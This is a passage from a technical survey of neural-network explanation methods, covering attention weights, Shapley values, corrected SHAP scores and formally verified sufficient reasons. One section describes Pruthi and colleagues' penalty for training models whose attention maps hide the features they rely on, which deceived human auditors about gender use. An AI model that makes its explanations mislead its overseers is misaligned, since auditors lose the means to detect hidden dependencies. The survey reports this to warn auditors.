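| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On IMDb, the adversarial network's attention weights are very different from the ordinary network's. It predicts equally well, but its weights are much less useful to the small model. Ordinary attention weights therefore carry information about which words indicate the label. But a word that helps a second model may not be necessary for the first model's prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can give a plausible explanation, and that the adversarial networks should make anyone looking for the one faithful explanation of a prediction cautious.

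Later work questioned how far the adversarial results extend. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that an adversary that must copy the original model's mistakes has little freedom to find other patterns in the data. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial method failed to produce different weights for question answering or sentence inference.

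Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tested the inference from a small weight to irrelevance more directly. They chose words that the model needed and added a penalty to its training,

−λ log(1 − total attention on those words),

which grows as the words receive more attention. In one task, they labelled short biographies as male or female solely by the pronouns in them. A BiLSTM trained without the pronouns reached 63.3% accuracy. With the pronouns and no penalty, it reached 100%, and 96.8% of its attention was on them. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 100% while attention to the pronouns fell below 0.000001%.

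The model still depended on the pronouns, since nothing else could have given it perfect accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' attention weights to exactly zero, and the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent layers had already copied the information to neighbouring positions. A model without recurrent layers could not copy the information this way. During training, it had compensated for the pronouns' small weights by making their vectors larger, and its accuracy fell to about 50% when the weights were set to zero.

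The deception also worked on people. Three graduate students looked at attention maps from models that predicted whether someone was a physician or a surgeon, partly from gender. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions from the model with ordinary attention, but none from the model trained with the penalty, which was about equally accurate. These results show that an auditor can't rely on attention weights from a developer who has a reason to hide something. They don't show how often a small weight misleads by accident, because ordinary training does not reward a network for hiding what it uses.

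### Tests on recent language and vision models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven language models on four English tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, deleted the rest, and checked how often this preserved more of the prediction than keeping a random set of the same size. A method no better than chance would do so 50% of the time. They report that attention fell below 50% in 4 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 14 of 28 for gradients.

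The results for Llama-3.2 depended on how the experimenters removed the other tokens. On a sentence-inference task, attention beat random sets 86.4% of the time when they deleted the other tokens, but only 42.6% when they replaced them with tokens from other texts. For Qwen on the same task, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. For Llama-3.2, even the advantage over random sets did not hold when the other tokens were replaced, let alone for every completion.

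Changing attention directly can also have little effect. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax. This increased the attention these tokens received by 16–24% but had no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or a small Llama model. However, they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, while the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. The increase was also small in absolute terms, for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the Llama model.

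*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why models sometimes use a word that the prompt forbids. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the prompt received a mean attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. These are averages over heads and layers, so a few heads could still differ between failure and compliance.

For images, the evidence is mixed. Attention rollout combines the weights of successive layers into one map of the input. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tested rollout by removing image patches in the order it ranked them. Rollout separated important from unimportant patches less well than three other methods, scoring 0.27 on ImageNet against their 0.34 to 0.38. *CanopyFormer* (2026) ranked patches by mean attention in a standard model that maps forests. Deleting the top-ranked patches reduced the forest score about as much as deleting random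 ones, and much less than deleting forest patches first.

By contrast, rollout did best in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026). But the paper compared rollout on a transformer with other heat maps on convolutional networks. Rollout may have done best only because the transformer's predictions were more sensitive to missing pixels, whichever method chose them.

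Attention is more useful for attribution when the heads are weighted by learned coefficients. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) give each head a coefficient and score a piece of text by the weighted sum of the attention it receives. To learn the coefficients, they masked a random half of the tokens in all layers and heads, 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. Averaging attention over the heads worked poorly for one model, Phi-3.5-mini. The learned combination predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods that run many ablations for every new example, and it took less than half as long as one forward pass.

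Like gradients, such scores can suggest what to test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues improved a model's answers by using the scores to drop low-scoring passages before it answered a question. But the scores of separate passages are added together, so they miss joint effects, as other additive scores do. The ablations also only removed text, so a low score does not show what would happen if a passage were replaced with different text.

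## Shapley values: averages over completions

Shapley values average the output over the completions, whereas a sufficient reason requires the same label in every completion. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 to divide the worth of a cooperative game among its players. In machine learning the players are features, and SHAP, a software tool from 2017, has made Shapley values the best-known form of feature attribution.

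For a set S of features, let v(S) be the average output when the features in S keep their values from the input x and the others vary at random:

v(S) = average of f(x_S; z_rest) over z.

When the output is 0 or 1, v(S) is simply the share of completions with label 1. The Shapley value of feature i, among n features, is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The difference in round brackets is the change in the average when i is fixed as well. To see where the fraction comes from, imagine fixing all the features one after another in a random order. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i.

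For the example network at (1, 1, 0, 0), with all sixteen 0/1 inputs equally likely, the averages are:

| Fixed features | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Fixing d never changes an average, so the Shapley value of d is 0. For c, the table below combines each set with the same set plus d and adds their weights.

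| Already fixed (with or without d) | Average before | Average with c = 0 | Change | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1/12 |
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| b | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/6 | −1/24 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The products add up to −1/8. The same calculation gives 1/4 for a and 3/8 for b. The four values sum to 1/2, the difference between the actual output, 1, and the average output, 1/2.

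Fixing c changes the average output only if c is fixed before a. In that case a is still free, and c decides the output in the half of the completions where a is 0, so fixing c at 0 lowers the average by 1/4. The two orders are equally likely, so the score of c is half of −1/4, or −1/8. This score comes entirely from completions with a = 0, which the sufficient reason {a, b} rules out.

More generally, once S is a sufficient reason, fixing another feature cannot change the average (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*). Every non-zero term in a Shapley value therefore comes from a set that does not guarantee the label.

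Shapley values thus distinguish c from d at (1, 1, 0, 0), which neither the gradient nor the sufficient reason does. If the network ignored c, the change would be zero in every row, so c's value of −1/8 proves that the output depends on c for some input.

### The dispute over locally redundant features

At (1, 1, 0, 0), c is locally redundant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason. Marques-Silva and Huang say that such a feature should not have a score, and that a non-zero score leads people to examine features that have nothing to do with the prediction. One example in Huang and Marques-Silva is the same function as the example network without d. At (1, 0, 1), where the label is 0, the third feature gets a score of 1/8 although the first two determine the label.

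Their more striking case is the four-feature decision tree that they also use to illustrate local redundancy. At (0, 0, 0, 0), the label is 0 and feature 1 is locally redundant, yet its Shapley value of 0.172 is the largest in absolute terms. The other three features have −0.120 each.

Feature 1's score is positive because the tree gives label 1 to 3 of its 16 inputs, all with feature 1 at 0, so fixing feature 1 at 0 doubles the average from 3/16 to 3/8. The score correctly reflects how this value moves the average, making label 1 more likely even though the actual label is 0. But sorting the features by absolute score to find out what produced the 0 puts first the only feature that did not contribute to it.

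Marques-Silva and Huang reject the argument based on the sign, because feature 1 plays no part in setting the prediction to 0 or in changing it. They also checked every non-constant Boolean function of four variables at all 16 inputs. In the table, a feature is "relevant" if it belongs to at least one minimal reason.

| Case | Functions with at least one such input | Share of all inputs, at most |
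|---|---|---|
| A locally redundant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| A locally redundant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| The same, with both scores of the same sign | 11.65% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| A locally redundant feature has the largest absolute score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The middle column gives their figures, which count a function even if only one of its 16 inputs shows the problem. The last column divides their number of recorded cases by the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input. This gives an upper limit on the share of combinations that show the problem, because one input can produce several cases. The third row shows that opposite signs cannot explain every reversed ranking, but such reversals are much rarer per prediction than per function.

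A feature can be redundant at one input and decisive at another, and a method that averages over other inputs will usually reflect that, so the first row is hardly evidence of an error. Marques-Silva and Huang quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 claim that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. The claim is false if "no influence" means local redundancy. But the axiom behind it is weaker and requires a zero only for features that don't change v(S) for any set S. At (1, 1, 0, 0), this is true of d but not of c.

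A reader can conclude from the non-zero score for c that deleting column c could break the classifier, but would be wrong to conclude that c could change the label while a and b stay at 1.

### Relevant features with a score of zero

The opposite failure, in which a feature in a minimal reason gets a Shapley value of 0, is harder to defend. Huang and Marques-Silva also give an example of this. At (1, 1, 1, 0), the minimal reasons are {a, b} and {b, c}, and the Shapley values are 0 for a, 3/8 for b, 1/8 for c and 0 for d. Fixing a at 1 raises the average from 3/4 to 1 if only b is already fixed, because the network then returns b. If only c is already fixed, it lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2, because the network no longer returns c. The two changes have equal weights and cancel.

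Here a belongs to a minimal reason, and at other inputs it determines the label by itself. It is therefore relevant in both senses, yet its Shapley value is zero, the same as that of d, which the network never uses. So a Shapley value of zero does not guarantee that a feature is irrelevant in either sense.

Létoffé and colleagues construct a regression model in which the cancellation hides the only feature that counts. It has two 0/1 features:

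- If x1 = 1, the output is 1.
- If x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the output is 3/2.
- If x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, the output is −1/2.

At (1, 1), fixing x1 guarantees an output of 1, whatever x2 is. But fixing x1 first raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, and fixing it after x2 lowers the average from 5/4 to 1. These changes cancel, so x1 has a Shapley value of 0, and x2 gets the whole difference of 1/4 between the output and its average.

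Much of the trouble in this case comes from averaging outputs that are above and below the present one. If we replace the output with 1 when it equals the present value and with 0 otherwise, the ordinary Shapley values become 1/2 for x1 and 0 for x2, as the critics would want. This change does not help with a at (1, 1, 1, 0), where the output is already 0 or 1.

The problem also arises in continuous models, not just those that jump between a few values. Létoffé and colleagues describe one with two real-valued features and a limited slope. At the input (1, 1), holding the first feature at 1 guarantees an output of 1, but that feature's score is zero while the second feature's score is nonzero.

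In a 2025 passage quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, He and Shaposhnik acknowledge such criticism but point to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and its part in published discoveries. Others recommend that domain experts check the scores. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour and that experts' checks are error-prone for complex models. Both sides may be right about different uses. A researcher who tests each suggestion in a laboratory loses little if a relevant feature occasionally scores zero, but an auditor who drops that feature from an investigation because of its score may never discover the mistake.

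### A score built on sufficiency

In papers from 2024 and 2025, the critics proposed a repair that keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the average:

v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient reason, and 0 otherwise.

Létoffé and colleagues call the results corrected SHAP scores. When we fix the features one at a time, exactly one of them completes a sufficient reason. A feature's corrected score is the fraction of orders in which that feature completes the sufficient reason.

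| Prediction | Ordinary Shapley values | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Example network at (1, 1, 0, 0): a, b, c, d | 1/4, 3/8, −1/8, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 |
| Example network at (1, 1, 1, 0): a, b, c, d | 0, 3/8, 1/8, 0 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6, 0 |
| Decision tree at (0, 0, 0, 0): features 1 to 4 | 0.172, −0.120, −0.120, −0.120 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Regression model at (1, 1): x1, x2 | 0, 1/4 | 1, 0 |

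A corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is locally redundant. Fixing more features can make an insufficient set sufficient but never the reverse, so every change is 0 or 1 and the changes cannot cancel. A feature in a minimal reason completes that reason in at least one order, which makes its score positive. The score of a locally redundant feature is zero because the feature never completes a minimal reason.

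The repair also removes the dependence on how the classes are numbered, because sufficiency depends only on whether the class stays the same. Averaging requires a numerical output, so numbering three classes 0, 1 and 7 instead of 0, 1 and 2 can change the Shapley values.

However, the corrected scores no longer distinguish c from d at (1, 1, 0, 0), since both are locally redundant. They also have no sign, so they cannot show that a feature's value made another label more likely. They treat a set that keeps the label in all but one of a million completions the same as a set that keeps it in half of them, because neither is sufficient.

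Scores that correctly identify redundant features can also be harder to compute than ordinary Shapley values. Researchers have found polynomial-time algorithms for ordinary Shapley values on a class of Boolean circuits that includes binary decision trees. Huang and Marques-Silva note that deciding local redundancy for the same class is NP-complete. Computing any score that is zero exactly for the locally redundant features would settle which features are redundant, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute such a score for all these circuits unless P = NP. Their first proposed score ranks features by how often they occur in minimal reasons and gives small reasons more weight. It requires a list of all the minimal reasons, which can be exponentially long.

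The tool nuSHAP estimates corrected scores by sampling orders of the features. For complex models, it replaces the proof of sufficiency with a check on a finite sample. A set of features passes if every sampled input that matches x on those features gets the same prediction as x. Létoffé and colleagues describe this check as rigorous, but it is rigorous only for the sample. If the sample consists of training rows and one column holds a unique customer number, no other row has x's number. That column therefore passes the check by itself and gets a positive score, even if the network's predictions don't depend on it.

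In their experiments, Létoffé and colleagues gave nuSHAP the inputs that SHAP had sampled, rather than raw training rows. They compared the two rankings using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top few features. The mean overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris flower data, 0.37 for logistic regression on the Adult data, and 0.00 for a convolutional network on 20 handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the tools, which fits the digits well but not the iris data. The comparison can't show which ranking is better, because the two scores measure different things.

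### Two meanings of "conditional"

Conditional irrelevance is a claim about all completions in which certain features keep their values. In work on Shapley values, "conditional" usually describes how to choose random values for the free features.

Independent averaging draws the free features without regard to the fixed ones, for example by copying them from randomly chosen rows of a dataset. Conditional averaging draws them only from inputs that share the fixed values:

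v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

If the features are statistically independent, as in the calculations with uniform 0/1 inputs, the two methods give the same result. They can differ greatly when features are correlated. Suppose that a, b and c are independent and uniform as before, but d is always equal to b. At the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the Shapley values are:

| Averaging | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
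| Independent | 1/4 | 3/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| Conditional | 7/24 | 1/6 | −1/8 | 1/6 |

Under conditional averaging, d gets the same Shapley value as b because the two features carry the same information, even though both of the network's weights on d are zero. Fixing d at 1 leaves only inputs with b = 1, which raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4.

Under independent averaging, a feature d that the network never uses scores zero, whatever the data. The network's output on each mixed input (x_S; z_rest) is the same whether d comes from x or from z, so every change averaged into the score is zero. A non-zero score under independent averaging therefore refutes unconditional irrelevance, but a non-zero score under conditional averaging does not.

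The better method depends on what the score is for. In the earlier population, d records membership of a group, c always equals d, and a is always 0, so the network gives label 1 to members only. If half the people are members, independent averaging gives a member's c a score of 1/2 and d a score of 0, while conditional averaging gives each 1/4. The independent scores correctly show that the network reads c, not d. The conditional scores show that its decisions follow group membership, which an auditor may care about more, but they do not show that the network reads d.

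Independent averaging has a drawback too, because it runs the network on combinations, such as c = 1 with d = 0, that never occur in this population.

### Verified SHAP

All the scores above are exact, but SHAP normally estimates them from a sample of feature sets, and the estimates can be poor. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's estimates with exact values on 3,200 predictions of decision trees with six to ten features. SHAP put all the features in the right order for only 113 predictions, or 3.5%. For about 70% of predictions, it ordered at most eight of the 15 to 45 pairs of features wrongly.

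For neural networks, exact values have been hard to get, because the formula covers 2^(n−1) sets for each of n features. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, use methods from neural network verification to handle many sets at once. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, computes a lower and an upper bound on each Shapley value and narrows the gap step by step:

1. It starts with a single group, or branch, that contains all the sets.
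2. For each branch, it calculates a range that covers the change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every set S in the branch. To do so, it describes a set by a list of ones (fixed) and zeros (free), lets the undecided entries take any value from 0 to 1, and passes the resulting ranges through the network.
3. It multiplies each range by the total weight of its branch and adds up the results, which gives bounds on the Shapley value.
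4. It splits the branches that contribute most to the gap. One half gets the sets that contain a chosen feature, the other half the sets that do not. Then it repeats the calculation.

If the splits in a branch have decided s features, of which r are in the sets, the branch's total weight is 1 / ((s + 1) · C(s, r)), where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r features out of s. The algorithm therefore never has to list the sets in a branch.

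In the example network, one split is enough to compute the Shapley value of c exactly. Before the split, the change from adding c to a set is only known to lie between −1/4 and 0, so the Shapley value lies in that range too. Splitting on a gives two branches, each with weight 1/2. The change is 0 for every set that contains a and −1/4 for every set that does not, so each branch's range shrinks to a single number, and the Shapley value is exactly 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · (−1/4) = −1/8.

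The method generally finishes early when, within large branches, the change is constant or the network is close to linear. In the worst case, it has to examine every set separately. Boetius and colleagues tested it on small fully connected networks, using 100 rows of data to supply the values of free features. The table gives median times in seconds over ten inputs. "Within 10%" means that half the distance between the bounds is at most 10% of the network output being explained.

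| Data | Features | Units per hidden layer | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20 | 8 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto | 25 | 32, 32 | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel | 27 | 8, 8 | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | 269 | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | 13 | – | – |

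A dash means that the run took more than ten minutes or ran out of graphics card memory. The standard program, which goes through all the sets, was faster on the German data, at 9 seconds, but ran out of memory with 22 or more features. The number of features alone does not determine the difficulty. Sonar reached the 10% level fastest, while the bounds never became tight on three other datasets, which have 28, 56 and 58 features.

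The largest exact result is for a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. Boetius and colleagues divided the image into 64 squares and treated each as one feature, which gives 2^64 (more than 10^19) sets of features. VeriSHAP computed the exact values in 34 seconds because the output was constant over many of the sets. The researchers replaced every free square with zeros, so each set had only one completion and no averaging over completions was needed.

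A single run of an estimator gives a quick impression in much less time than VeriSHAP takes, but it does not show how large its error is. Neither of the two estimators in the main comparison, KernelSHAP and TreeMSR, reached VeriSHAP's accuracy before running out of memory. Boetius and colleagues present exact values partly as a standard for judging estimators. They acknowledge the critiques of SHAP and say they do not aim to defend its axioms.

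### Why a proved value is still an average

A proof that the Shapley value of c is exactly −1/8 makes the number certain, but the number is still an average over completions rather than a claim about every completion.

Suppose a is 0 with probability p instead of 1/2, independently of the other features. At (1, 1, 0, 0), fixing c before a now lowers the average by p/2, so the Shapley value of c is −p/4. With p = 1/1000, it is −0.00025. The network has not changed, and c still decides the label whenever a is 0, but its score has shrunk because such inputs are rare. Bounds with a half-range of 1% of the output could not distinguish this score from zero.

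The finite set of background rows makes the problem worse. If the free features come from 100 random rows and p is 1/1000, the probability that a is 1 in all of them is about 90%. In that case the exact Shapley value of c is 0, and VeriSHAP would prove it. The value is also 0 if zeros replace the free features, as in the digit experiment, because c is already 0 at this input, so fixing it changes nothing.

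Proved bounds are more informative when they exclude zero, because under independent averaging they then establish that the output depends on the feature, which no estimate can do. If the bounds for c are −0.13 and −0.12, adding c to at least one set S changes the average output. The completions of S must then include two inputs that differ only in c and have different outputs. Anyone who finds such a pair can check the claim by running the network on both.

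## Computing the certificates and what they cost

A verifier answers a question about one set of features at a time, so finding a minimal sufficient reason takes a series of questions. The standard procedure is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed, which always guarantees the label, and goes through the features in some order:

1. Free the next feature, along with all the features that are already free.
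2. Ask the verifier whether the label stays the same for every allowed completion.
3. If the verifier proves that it does, leave the feature free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the feature again for good.

For the example network at (1, 1, 1, 0), with the order a, b, c, d, this takes four queries. Freeing a succeeds because b and c are both 1. Freeing b as well fails at (1, 0, 1, 0), which has label 0. Freeing a and c fails at (0, 1, 0, 0). Freeing a and d succeeds, which leaves {b, c} as the reason.

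One pass is enough to make the result subset-minimal. The free set only grows, so if a counterexample showed early on that a feature had to stay fixed, freeing that feature at the end would still allow the same counterexample.

The order matters at a single input because freeing one feature can make it impossible to free another. At (1, 1, 1, 0), either a or c can vary, but not both, so the algorithm frees whichever comes first and keeps the other. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) ran the same verifier with different orders on a traffic-sign network with only 20 ReLUs. The average reason had 737 pixels with one order and 352 with another.

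The same algorithm finds the minimal global sufficient reason if each query covers all inputs. The order of the queries then doesn't matter, because a feature's query succeeds exactly when the feature is unconditionally irrelevant, regardless of which features the algorithm has already freed. The queries could therefore run in parallel.

### How hard the questions are

Deciding whether a set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. A yes/no question is in the class coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a counterexample, which can be checked with one run of the network. "Complete" means that the question is as hard as any in the class. All known algorithms for coNP-complete questions take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case.

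Bassan and colleagues collect and extend results of this kind in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. They state the results for 0/1 features and say that many also hold for real-valued features.

| Question about a ReLU network | At one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set with at most k features? | Σ2-complete | coNP-complete |
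| Is this feature redundant? | Π2-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature necessary? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What share of completions keeps the label? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Σ2 contains questions that ask whether some choice satisfies a condition in every case. Here the choice is a set of at most k features, and the cases are its completions. Checking a single proposed set is already coNP-complete. Π2 contains questions that ask whether, for every choice, some case satisfies a condition. A feature is locally redundant if, for every set that contains it, either the set remains sufficient without the feature or some completion shows that the set was never sufficient. Under standard assumptions, a polynomial number of verifier queries cannot answer every Σ2- or Π2-complete question, even if each query took no time. The class #P, in the last row, covers counting problems,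 which are at least as hard.

Finding a smallest sufficient set is easier globally because there is only one minimal set, so the deletion algorithm returns the smallest one after n queries. There is also a short proof when no set of a given size is sufficient. For the example network, three pairs of inputs with different labels, one differing only in a, one only in b and one only in c, show that no two features form a global sufficient reason. At a single input, such a list may not exist, because a feature can be in one minimal reason and not in another. Ruling out a reason with k features can then mean ruling out every set of that size separately.

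This difference matters only for finding the smallest reason or checking whether a feature is locally redundant. Finding a subset-minimal reason at one input also takes n queries, and nearly all the tools compute only that kind of reason.

Necessity, by contrast, is easier to check at one input than at all inputs. With 0/1 features, one can check whether a feature is necessary at one input by flipping it and running the network again. Showing that it is necessary at every input requires a proof over the whole domain.

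The global search is in an easier complexity class, but it can still find that no feature is irrelevant. Unconditional irrelevance implies conditional irrelevance at every input, so fewer regions can have it. In a fully connected network after ordinary training, the global search will often end with all n features still in the set. Queries in the same complexity class can also take very different amounts of time. A global query covers two copies of the network and the whole domain, whereas a query at one input keeps many features fixed and, in most tools, lets the others vary only by a small amount ε.

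Linear models show the opposite pattern. Checking a set at one input is easy, because one can give each free feature its worst value and compare the sum with the threshold. Checking a set globally is coNP-complete for 0/1 features. Suppose four features have weights 10, 20, 40 and 1, and the label is 1 when the sum is at least 35. The fourth feature can change the label only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 34, and no combination of them does. With many weights, finding out whether some of them add up to a given number is the subset-sum problem, which is known to be hard. The global check becomes easy if the features range over intervals. The sum can then take every value between its minimum and its maximum, so any feature with a non-zero weight can change the label, unless the label is constant.

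### Better orders and fewer queries

Most work on speed concerns single inputs. An image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 queries, each of them coNP-complete, so a tool can save time by making fewer queries or easier ones. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does both with VeriX+, the successor to a tool that freed one pixel at a time.

VeriX+ orders the features by varying each one alone by up to ε and computing a guaranteed lower bound on the score of the predicted class. Features with the highest bounds come first because they are the least likely to change the predicted class.

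VeriX+ then tests features in batches. If a query proves that half of the features can vary together, VeriX+ frees that half at once, and if the query fails, it splits the half again. The resulting reason is the same as when features are tested one at a time in the same order. Two queries are enough when all the features can be freed, but when none can, batching takes more queries than testing features one at a time. By the recurrence that Wu and colleagues give, 1,024 features then take 1,535 queries.

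Third, VeriX+ saves time through the order in which it checks classes. With ten classes, a proof has to rule out the nine other than the predicted one. VeriX+ starts with the highest-scoring of these because it is the most likely to yield a counterexample, which ends the query.

For one handwritten digit, the reason shrank from 187 pixels to 137 and the time fell from 635 seconds to 51. For one traffic sign, the reason shrank from 276 pixels to 117 and the time fell from 703 seconds to 49. A variant based on QuickXplain, an older algorithm, also tests the second half of a batch when the first half fails. It tends to find smaller reasons but takes longer.

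### Freeing many features with one linear bound

The batches still have to be put in order, and choosing a good order requires some idea of which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this circularity by scoring all the features at once.

The example network shows how. The output of a ReLU is never below its input and never below 0. Using the first fact for one unit and the second for the other gives a linear lower bound that holds for every input:

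score ≥ a + b − 1.

At (1, 1, 0, 0), the bound equals 1, which exceeds the threshold by a margin of 1/2. If every feature can range from 0 to 1, varying c or d doesn't lower the bound, but varying a or b can lower it by 1, which is more than the margin. One bound therefore certifies the free set {c, d} in a single step. If each feature can move by at most 0.2, a and b can each lower the bound by 0.2. Their total of 0.4 is within the margin, so all four features can vary together.

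Two features that can each vary alone without changing the prediction may change it when they vary together. However, the features' worst-case effects can safely be added if they are computed from the same linear bound. That bound holds for every input in the domain, including those where several features change at once, and the worst case of a linear sum is the sum of its terms' worst cases.

The choice of bound decides which features look cheap. At (1, 1, 1, 0), the bound above frees c and d again. Using the other fact for the second unit gives

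score ≥ (a + b − 1) + (c − a) = b + c − 1,

which frees a and d instead. Each bound finds one of the two minimal reasons at this input and misses the other.

With more than two classes, there is one bound and one budget per rival class. Let g_i(z) be the score of rival i minus the score of the predicted class. The verifier supplies weights W_i and a constant w_i such that

g_i(z) ≤ W_i · z + w_i for every z in the domain.

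The maximum increase for feature j against rival i is the most that changing j can raise the right-hand side. The features in a set A can vary freely if, for every rival, the right-hand side at x plus the maximum increases for all features in A is at most zero.

Finding the largest such set is a knapsack problem with several weight limits, which is NP-hard in general. FAME instead repeatedly frees the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with budgets of 10 and 20 and three features that use 2 and 8, 7 and 4, and 3 and 3. Their largest shares are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, so the rule frees the third feature and then the first. The second stays fixed because freeing it would bring the total against the first rival to 12, over its budget of 10. In the experiments, this rule was nine to thirteen times as fast as an exact solver in a single round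 and left at most about nine more features fixed on average.

Bounds get looser as more features vary. FAME therefore computes them for inputs in which at most m features change, certifies a batch of at most m features as free to vary, and then computes new bounds with that batch free. It repeats this until it can free no more batches, then tests the remaining features one by one. The resulting set is sufficient but minimal only relative to the bounds, and a stronger verifier might free more features. Boumazouza and colleagues can therefore pass the set to VeriX+, which finishes minimizing it with an exact verifier.

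The comparison ran on an Apple M2 Pro with 16 GB of memory. Pixel values could change by at most ε = 0.05 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 0.01 for traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives the average number of features in the reason and the average time.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
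| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

The most striking result is in the last row, where FAME returns a smaller set than VeriX+ in 7.4 seconds, a twenty-fifth of the time. At that point, the set has not been proven minimal. With the proof, FAME takes 138 seconds in total, only a quarter less than VeriX+. The extra 131 seconds only confirmed that the set was already minimal.

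On the fully connected MNIST network, the combined method saves almost no time, but it leaves 224 of the 784 pixels instead of 280. On the fully connected GTSRB network, its sets are larger than those of VeriX+, which is possible even though both are minimal, because minimal reasons can differ in size. A single round of FAME left an average of only 243 features on that network, which is harder to explain because further rounds can only free more features. The two averages must therefore differ in something besides the number of rounds.

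These networks are tiny, and the fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten units each. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network, ResNet-2B, on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) with ε = 2/255 and a data-centre graphics card. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels in a single round and 476 with repeated rounds, which took 32 minutes per image. The paper reports 241 for the full procedure, which only adds the one-by-one tests at the end. Those tests can't remove pixels from the free set, so the two figures are inconsistent, and the certified share of the image could be about a quarter or nearly half.

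### Smaller networks and networks built for proofs

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues simplify the network itself. They merge units that have similar outputs over the domain into one unit, whose output is a range covering all of theirs. Suppose two units output values from 0.9 to 1 and from 0.95 to 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 3. Together they add between 4.65 and 5 to the next layer's input. A merged unit with the range from 0.9 to 1 and weight 5 adds between 4.5 and 5, which includes every possible value and some impossible ones.

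A set of features that guarantees the label in the reduced network therefore also guarantees it in the original. A set that fails in the reduced network may still guarantee the label in the original, because the impossible values may have caused the failure. The procedure then moves to a somewhat larger network and tries to free more features, continuing up to the original network if necessary. Each reason is a subset of the one before, so a user who stops early still has a valid reason, although it may be larger than necessary.

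Developers can also choose an architecture that makes proofs cheap. A neural additive model gives every feature its own small network and adds up the outputs:

score = constant + f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n).

For each feature, a verifier computes the largest loss of score that the feature can cause. Since no two features interact, the largest joint loss is exactly the sum of these losses, whereas in FAME the sum is only a bound. Freeing features in order of increasing loss until the budget runs out therefore gives a smallest sufficient reason, not just a subset-minimal one. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of queries then grows only linearly with the number of features.

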